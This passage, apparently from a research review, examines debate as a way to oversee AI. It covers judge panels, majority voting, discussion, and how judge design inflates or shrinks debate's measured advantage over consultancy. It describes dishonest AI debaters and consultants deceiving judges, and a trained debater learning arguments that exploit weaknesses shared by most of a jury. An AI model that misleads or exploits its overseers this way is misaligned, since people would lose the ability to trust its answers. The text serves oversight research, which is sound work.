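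Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain from pooling verdicts comes more from varied judges or from varied debates. An experimenter could find out by having six people judge the same transcript and another six each judge a different one. If varied debates explain the gain, a developer could rerun the debate several times and would not need a large panel.

### Different models with the same mistakes

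Judges that use different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether an answer is correct, without a debate to read. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten three-judge juries drawn from five models was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges as good as Phi-4 would have reached about 97% if their errors were independent, but the top models shared most of their mistakes.

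*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used a majority vote for a different reason. Its three judges looked for science solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so a single judge's result would have depended heavily on the choice of model. Gemini and Claude agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This works out to the same verdict on about 93% of the solutions, so GPT-5.2's vote could change the outcome only on the other 7% or so.

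Frequent disagreement does not make a panel useful either. Prasad and Nguyen tried to score their policy debates with a jury of models, but only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. They considered this poor reliability and did not base their main conclusions on the jury. On policy questions with no recorded answer, nobody can check whether such disagreement reflects independent judgement or noise.

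### An experiment with ten topics and two starting beliefs

In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether human oversight would improve if developers weighted raters' judgements by confidence, pooled them, or let raters talk to each other before judging. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment that tested all three in debates judged by 507 people and eight language models.

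The researchers wrote ten pairs of true and false claims about each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim was that the government only funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

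Before the debate, each participant chose between two general statements, for example, that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between the two specific claims and rated their confidence. After reading the debate, they answered again.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates in three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. Each copy had to stay consistent with one of the general statements. The team feared that the debater with the false claim would otherwise drift towards the truth and just reword it. The debater for the false claim about aviation therefore argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

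### People and models judging alone

| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Majority of three, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Three votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, slightly more people switched to the wrong claim than to the right one. Debate most helped those who began with the false general belief, raising their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this was still below half.

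The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The single judges started at 41.3%, below chance, while the people who read debates before joining a discussion started at about 51%. Among everyone who judged the same claim before and after a debate, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The group was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that corrected beliefs carry over to related claims, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

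The models already answered most questions correctly, so there was little room for improvement. Debate significantly improved accuracy for GPT-5.2, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, but the drop was significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which went from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of that drop came from a bias toward whichever side appeared first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

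The team wrote a general belief into each judge model's instructions, true in half the cases and false in the other half. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. The other three large models hardly changed on average. Debate tended to push two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, further towards the belief in their instructions, so gains with true beliefs roughly offset losses with false ones. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

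These results are weaker evidence about persuasion than the human results. The model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

### Three people voting

Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their human participants into 72 panels of three and counted each panel's votes, though its members never met. The members of each panel had read the same debate, so differences between transcripts cannot explain any gain from pooling, whereas they might in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

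The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares weighted panels before the debate with the same panels after it. Most of this gain comes from reading the debate, so it does not show how much better a panel is than one judge. A rough estimate of that difference starts from the 58.6% accuracy of everyone who answered about the same claim after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority verdict 62.8% of the time, and the panels did so 62.5% of the time without weighting. Pooling therefore seems to have added about four points, as expected for independent judges. Weighting by confidence corrected two more of the 72 panels.

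Voting also preserved shared errors. With weighted votes, panels reached 86.1% when most members began with the true general belief, but only 44.4% when most began with the false one, up from 19.4% before the debate.

### Model panels and the effect of discussion

The main model panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues drew the judges for the varied panels from all five large models and gave each judge a persona with attributes such as religion and political affiliation. In half the panels, the judges with the true belief had a majority of one, and in the other half those with the false belief did.

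| Model panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three copies | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Majority vote, seven copies | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Weighted vote, three copies | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Weighted vote, seven copies | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Discussion, three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Discussion until agreement, three copies | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
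| Discussion, three varied judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Discussion, seven varied judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Debate did not significantly improve any of the panels, and seven judges did no better than three. The design made it hard for voting to help because it used equal numbers of panels with true-belief and false-belief majorities. The average had to stay near 50% unless debate changed the judges' minds. After the debate, three-judge panels with a true-belief majority were right 95.5% of the time, and those with a false-belief majority were right 12.1% of the time.

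Weighting verdicts by confidence did not correct panels in which most judges held a false belief. Such judges were more confident when they were wrong, because the right answer contradicted their instructions.

Discussion moved the copies toward the majority answer. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong answer, even though the correct judges had reported more confidence.

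Requiring panels to agree produced the lowest score. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points during the discussion, but part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the team counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong.

Varied panels of seven lost three points of accuracy during the debate, then improved significantly during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Outnumbered judges in these panels gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues point out that they varied models and personas together, so either could be responsible. The varied judges also began with higher accuracy and were less influenced by false beliefs in their instructions. Discussion may have helped because some members still relied on what they knew. The team did not test whether varied panels would do as well by voting without discussion.

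Discussion did not help people either. Groups of two to four chatted online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. In another version, each person exchanged short messages with two models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. *SLMJury* also found that no group of small models did better after discussion than its strongest member did alone.

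### Whether a jury is harder to fool

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a second 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this concern to debate. They argue, according to Carro and colleagues, that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

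A debater trained against one judge can win by exploiting a single weakness, such as a bias toward technical language, but against a panel it needs an argument that fools most of the judges. Suppose a trick works on 30% of possible judges. It fools a majority of three randomly chosen judges 21.6% of the time and a majority of seven 12.6% of the time. But if the trick works on 60% of possible judges, it fools a majority of three 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71.0% of the time.

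A jury protects against weaknesses that only a few of its judges have, but it makes widely shared weaknesses more dangerous. During training, a debater would stop benefiting from tricks that fool only a few judges and would learn the ones that fool most. Jury members therefore have to differ in the weaknesses a debater could exploit, and choosing judges with different developers or personas does not ensure this.

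Carro and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. When most of a panel shared a false belief, voting kept the error, and adding more copies did not help. The gains in varied panels are weaker evidence for juries because they came from discussion rather than independent votes.

None of these panels faced a debater trying to exploit it. The debaters argued for assigned claims, did not know what the judges believed and did not learn from the verdicts. The team therefore notes that its results concern average performance, while the case for juries depends on the worst argument a debater can find. Testing that case would require training one set of debaters against a single judge and another against a varied panel, and checking both sets of verdicts against known answers throughout training.

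## How judge design changes the measured advantage of debate over consultancy

Debate's measured advantage is the accuracy of judges in debates minus their accuracy in consultancies:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{debate accuracy} - \text{consultancy accuracy}$$

Debate's measured advantage over consultancy grows equally whether judges do better in debates or worse in consultancies. Only better verdicts in debates show that an opponent helps the judge, because poor verdicts in consultancies may just mean that the experimenter picked a judge who gives in easily to a single expert.

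### A judge who believes every consultant

Suppose a judge hears 100 debates and 100 consultancies, and decides 80 of the debates correctly. The consultant defends the right answer in 50 of the consultancies and the wrong answer in the rest. If the judge believes every consultant, 50 verdicts are right and debate's advantage is 30 percentage points. A more sceptical judge who also decides 80 debates correctly might believe 45 of the 50 honest consultants and reject 30 of the 50 dishonest ones. This judge is right in 75 consultancies, so debate's advantage is only 5 points.

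Let *h* be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and *d* the share of dishonest ones. When consultants are right half the time,

$$\text{trust rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + d) \qquad \text{consultancy accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + 1 - d)$$

A judge who trusts consultants 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, by believing every honest consultant and 80% of the dishonest ones.

This ceiling matters for the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024) called their model judge "way too exploitable by consultancy" because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues put the figure at over 90% for the strongest consultants. In the main comparison, the judge scored 54% in consultancies. If it believed the consultant 90% of the time, it would have believed 94% of the honest consultants and 86% of the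 dishonest ones.

Debates have no such ceiling. A trusting judge cannot believe two experts who contradict each other, so being too trusting lowers the judge's accuracy much less.

### The headline comparisons

| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points (not significant) |
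| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

In the last two rows, replacing GPT-4-Turbo with human judges raised accuracy by 12 points in debates and 24 points in consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell by more than half because the human judges were better mainly at resisting dishonest consultants.

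The top two rows involve the same pool of human judges, so the change between them comes mainly from the experts. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, but dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges notice when the model is dishonest because it lies badly, but still have some doubts when it is honest. From these figures, judges believed GPT-4 in about 44% of consultancies, so they were slightly too suspicious of it. Because GPT-4 lies badly even without an opponent, a debate opponent has little left to expose.

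The accuracy figures for human experts also don't account for length. Debates were only 68% as long as consultancies. If the researchers had ended consultancies at the length of a typical debate, debate's advantage might have been larger than 10 points.

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate had a similar advantage over consultancy for people judging alone (8.8 points), though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The advantage is almost 19 points when measured by how much each group changed from its first answers. The real effect probably lies between these figures, because the debate group happened to start below chance and would probably have recovered somewhat on its own.

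### Stronger judges when the text is hidden

Khan and colleagues also had their four model judges read identical transcripts on 400 questions. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate in debates but hardly any better in consultancies, so debate's advantage grew with the judge's ability. Debate also recovered a larger share of the performance gap than the other protocols, by a margin that widened as judges got stronger.

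As judges improved, consultancy recovered a smaller share of the accuracy gap between naive judges and judges with the story, partly because a higher score with the story widens that gap. Suppose a naive judge scores 48%, a judge with consultancy scores 54%, and a judge with the story scores 80%. Consultancy then recovers 6 of the 32 points, or 19%. If a stronger model scores 92% with the story and the other two scores stay the same, the share drops to 14%, even though its verdicts under consultancy are just as accurate.

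A stronger judge gains so little from consultancy partly because better reasoning can't supply a passage the consultant has left out. In a debate, the opponent may quote that passage, and a stronger judge is more likely to see why it matters.

The way speeches were selected may also have contributed to the trend. GPT-4-Turbo chose the drafts in best-of-N sampling, so when it was also the judge, it read speeches selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo, while the weaker judges read speeches selected to persuade a different model. In debates, both sides benefited from this selection, so its effects partly cancelled out, but a consultant has no opponent to offset them. Having another model, such as Claude 2.1, choose the drafts would show how much of the trend remains.

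When consultants' arguments were selected from more drafts, dishonest consultants gained more persuasiveness than honest ones, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues think this is because training had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. An experimenter can therefore widen debate's advantage by sampling more drafts, without changing the judge.

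*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested more judges. It measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but had about the same ratings as debaters. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA.

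On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, ability made little difference in either role. Kenton and colleagues point out that models probably already know many of the facts in BoolQ. If so, even the weaker judges may not have needed the debate.

These results support half of the earlier finding, that stronger judges get more out of debates. Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games, none of which was consultancy, so they could not measure debate's advantage over it. They also estimated that when the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% in the other games, even if models of intermediate strength help to bridge the gap. But a judge who guesses at random in a debate is right half the time, so a judge who is right 51.7% of the time has learned almost nothing from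 it. With a rating gap that large, debate could beat consultancy only if consultants reduced the judge's accuracy to below 50%.

### Stronger judges when they can check the answer

When the judge can see the whole problem, a stronger judge can reduce debate's advantage. In the programming debates of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger Qwen judge needed the critic less, and debate's lead shrank by about three quarters.

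The two results are compatible because a stronger judge still depends on the experts for evidence when the text is hidden, but depends on them less when it can see the program or proof itself. Experimenters therefore can't predict whether debate's advantage will grow or shrink as judges improve unless they know what the judge can check.

### A trained judge and stronger forms of consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much of debate's advantage would remain in a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning had made their judge less likely to accept a consultant's answer, and it accepted the fully trained consultants' answers about half the time, which is the correct rate when half of those answers are right.

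They also added two forms of consultancy in which the judge hears both sides. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, and these are the judge's average scores over different stages of their training:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches by one consultant | 68% | 9 points |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% | 5 points |
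| Double consultancy | Both consultants in one transcript, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% | 2 points |
| Debate | Both debaters, each replying after seeing the other's opening | 77% | – |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's general tendency to believe consultants. Suppose a judge assigns 80% probability to the right answer after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and 70% to the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. Scored separately, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so accuracy is 50%. In the ensemble, the right answer gets 80% from one session and 30% from the other, which averages to 55%, so the judge picks it. With averaging, even a judge that believes every consultant can score well if it believes the honest ones a little more.

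Seven of the nine points therefore came from letting the judge hear a case for both answers. At most two came from letting the debaters reply to each other, the feature that is supposed to make debate work. Judges were also as accurate after one round of speeches, when nobody could reply, as after two.

One published debate was about whether a family in a story was travelling as missionaries or to make money. In the second round, each debater replied that the other had misread a quotation and then repeated its own case. Arnesen and colleagues found other exchanges that look like refutation, but little evidence that they changed the judge's decisions. Larger models might write better rebuttals, so this result may not hold for them.

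Even debate's remaining two-point lead over double consultancy may not come from the debaters' replies to each other. The consultants were trained to persuade a judge who hears nobody else, and the same models were then reused for double consultancy. Over training, debaters increased the number of words they quoted from the story by 96%. Consultants reduced theirs by 70%, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. The judge in a double consultancy may therefore have had less evidence. Training models specifically for double consultancy would show whether debate keeps any lead.

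Debate kept its nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy when the judge was not too trusting. Accuracy also still rose as debaters became more persuasive, while no form of consultancy showed a similar rise. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but that decline did not reappear. Michael described the exploitable judge as a problem with that earlier result.

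Rebuttal may also have played a limited role because of the kind of debate used. In the 2018 proposal, the judge settles only one small point, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges had to weigh the full transcript. The judges in the study by Arnesen's team had to do the same. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far unstructured debate can serve as oversight.

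### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with nine datasets, 128 questions from each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the expert. When they assigned the answers the expert had to argue for, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was significant for the one dataset with images.

Comparing debate with the judge working alone gives a less favourable picture. On tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better than with no arguments at all. On text tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, the results were:

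| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks. A judge can therefore do clearly better with debate than with consultancy, yet do best with no experts at all. Any report of debate's advantage over consultancy should include the score of a judge working alone.

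Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training partly explains the weak results. Developers usually train and test models on direct questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. They suggest fine-tuning judges on debates, which might make them more accurate at judging debates without changing how well they answer questions on their own.

Their comparison also allowed consultants less text than the two earlier experiments did. Consultants and debaters had the same limit of 150 words per turn, so the judge of a debate could read twice as much expert text per round as the judge of a consultancy. The extra text probably made little difference, since cutting both protocols from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

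### Experts who choose their own side

If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge scores 50% only because the experimenter assigns consultants the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, where consultants choose which answer to argue for, the same judge scores whatever the consultant would score alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore specifies that consultants are wrong half the time when it summarises the evidence that judges do worse in consultancies.

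Kenton and colleagues tested this by reanalysing their existing transcripts and judgments. They asked the expert model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. In open debate, they treated the debater with that answer as the one who had chosen a side. Debate then lost its earlier advantage, as judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on tasks with a hidden article, and about equally accurate in the two on other tasks.

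The reason is that opponents help judges reject wrong choices but also make them doubt right ones. Suppose a judge in open consultancy is right 95% of the time when the expert has chosen correctly and 15% of the time when it hasn't. In open debate, the figures are 85% and 50%. If the expert chooses correctly with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{open consultancy:}\quad & 0.95q + 0.15(1-q)\\
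\text{open debate:}\quad & 0.85q + 0.50(1-q)
\end{aligned}$$

| How often the expert chooses correctly | Open consultancy | Open debate | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 12.5 points |
| 78% | 77.4% | 77.3% | About zero |
| 90% | 87.0% | 81.5% | −5.5 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same judge can favour either protocol depending on how reliable the expert is.

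Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure here, because a developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts most needs the judge to catch the model's mistakes. In the example, the judge catches half of the mistakes in open debate and 15% in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also consider catching mistakes the more important ability for training.

Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researcher who questioned the team's scoring granted that open consultancy is in some ways more realistic, but argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which an expert tries to mislead. Open consultancy tests how a judge does with a mostly reliable expert who is sometimes mistaken, while in balanced consultancy the expert may be lying and the judge has no reason to trust it.

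*Confirmation bias* adds a simpler comparison, with people who just defer to the model. If the model's advice is usually right, a protocol has to do better than deference before we can say it improves people's judgement.

A reader of a post about the study by Kenton and colleagues proposed a tougher test, in which the consultant would write eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever one the judge found most convincing. This simulates an expert who argues for whichever answer it can make most persuasive. A judge could still do well if the best argument for the truth was usually more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood. The reader noted that the test is somewhat unrealistic because it assumes the consultant can predict the judge perfectly.

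### The effect of each choice on the judge's side

The table below gives changes in accuracy in percentage points unless otherwise noted. "No controlled comparison" means none of the experiments discussed here varied the design choice while keeping the rest of the comparison the same.

| Choice | Evidence | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, hidden text | Khan and colleagues, 2024, four models up to GPT-4-Turbo | Rises | Hardly changes | Grows |
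| Stronger judge, visible problem | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026, Qwen3.5-122B for Qwen3.5-35B | +0.4 macro-F1 | +11.3 macro-F1 | 14.0 → 3.3 macro-F1 |
| People instead of a model | Khan and colleagues, 2024, compared with GPT-4-Turbo | +12 | +24 | 22 → 10 |
| Quotations without arguments | Khan and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | Rises | Rises | Direction unclear |
| Arguments without quotations | Khan and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | Falls | Falls | Direction unclear |
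| Simpler prompt, without instructions to distrust | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026, Qwen3.5-35B | About the same | Rises | 14.0 → 7.3 macro-F1 |
| Two to four worked examples | Khan and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | +6 | No controlled comparison | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning on human verdicts | Arnesen and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | Rises | Rises | 9 afterwards; no matching figure before |
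| Dropping the weakest 30% of human judges | Estimate from the data of Michael and colleagues, 2023 | +2 | +6 | 11 → 7; no controlled comparison |
| Practice, feedback or pay for human judges | – | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison | Unknown |
| Questions from the judge | Khan and colleagues, 2024 | No change for people; falls for models | No controlled comparison | Unknown |
| Up to six rounds | Khan and colleagues, 2024, model judges | Flat for GPT-4-Turbo; falls for weaker judges | Rises | Shrinks |
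| Three rounds instead of one | Kenton and colleagues, 2024, model judges | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Judge decides when to stop | – | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison | Unknown |
| Majority of three votes | Khan and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | +4 | 0 to −0.5 | Grows by about 4 |
| Pooled verdicts from several people | Khan and colleagues, 2024 | +7 to +10 with confidence weights | Rises | Direction unclear |

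The effects in the table can't be added up, because most come from a single judge model and one design choice may change the effect of another. For example, majority voting barely changed consultancy accuracy for a GPT-4-Turbo judge that accepted nearly every consultant's answer. With a judge that accepts half of the answers and is right more often than not about both honest and dishonest consultants, voting could raise accuracy in consultancies too.

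Several judge design choices affect consultancy results more than debate results. The largest effect in the table, the 24-point difference between human judges and GPT-4-Turbo, is one example. The measured advantage of debate can therefore be much larger or smaller in one study than in another, even if the debates are equally useful.

### Fair controls and choices that favour one protocol

Some controls remove accidental biases from the experiment without favoring debate or consultancy. These include keeping the amount of expert text per round equal and running each consultancy question twice, with the consultant arguing for a different answer each time. Randomly assigning judges to the two protocols is another, because otherwise the more careful or experienced judges may end up in one of them, as happened in the COVID-19 study.

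Other choices tend to favour debate, most clearly the use of a judge that trusts the experts too much. Selecting the experts' speeches with the same model that later judges them makes this excessive trust worse, and a majority vote does not remove it. Before comparing protocols, experimenters can check for it by counting how often the judge sides with consultants. If the rate is well above 50% under balanced assignment, some of debate's advantage comes from the judge's excessive trust.

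Extra rounds seem to favour consultancy, at least with model judges who can ask questions. Selecting human judges carefully also seems to favour it, since judges' performance varies more in consultancies than in debates. Either choice is fair if it matches how a developer would use the protocol. A company that can afford to use only skilled reviewers should test the protocol with skilled reviewers, even though an opposing debater may help them less than it would help average reviewers.

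The judge's instructions can favour either protocol, so the baseline prompt should be written as carefully as the one for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the prompt for the version with a single speaker, Alice, tells the judge that an absent opponent, Bob, wins if her answer is wrong. It also tells the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject a solution that relies on an advanced published result without proving it, since Alice might have invented the result. These warnings partly substitute for an opponent. Experimenters still have to test such instructions, since similar ones made the Qwen judge worse after consultancy.

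Rules about lying are harder to classify. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish every lie, partly because honest debaters may make mistakes, but judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This norm probably helps debate more than consultancy, since an opponent who has read the story can expose lies that a lone judge would miss. That advantage is a real benefit of having an opponent, not a flaw in the comparison. The norm can also backfire, for instance when a dishonest debater convinces the judge that the honest one has lied.

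The measured advantage also depends on how the judge's answers are scored. In experiments on QuALITY, the judge must choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In some of the debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge gives each debater a separate verdict and may reject both, so guessing has no fixed score of 50%. A ten-point advantage therefore does not mean the same thing in both experiments.

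Experimenters could make comparisons easier to interpret by reporting accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants. They could also calculate an ensembled consultancy score from existing sessions if consultants argued for both answers to each question and the judge's confidence was recorded. This score averages a model judge's probabilities for each answer across the two sessions. Human judges can hear about a story only once, so their two probabilities would have to come from different people. If debate's lead over this score is much smaller than its lead over ordinary consultancy, much of the original advantage came from the consultancy judge hearing only one side.
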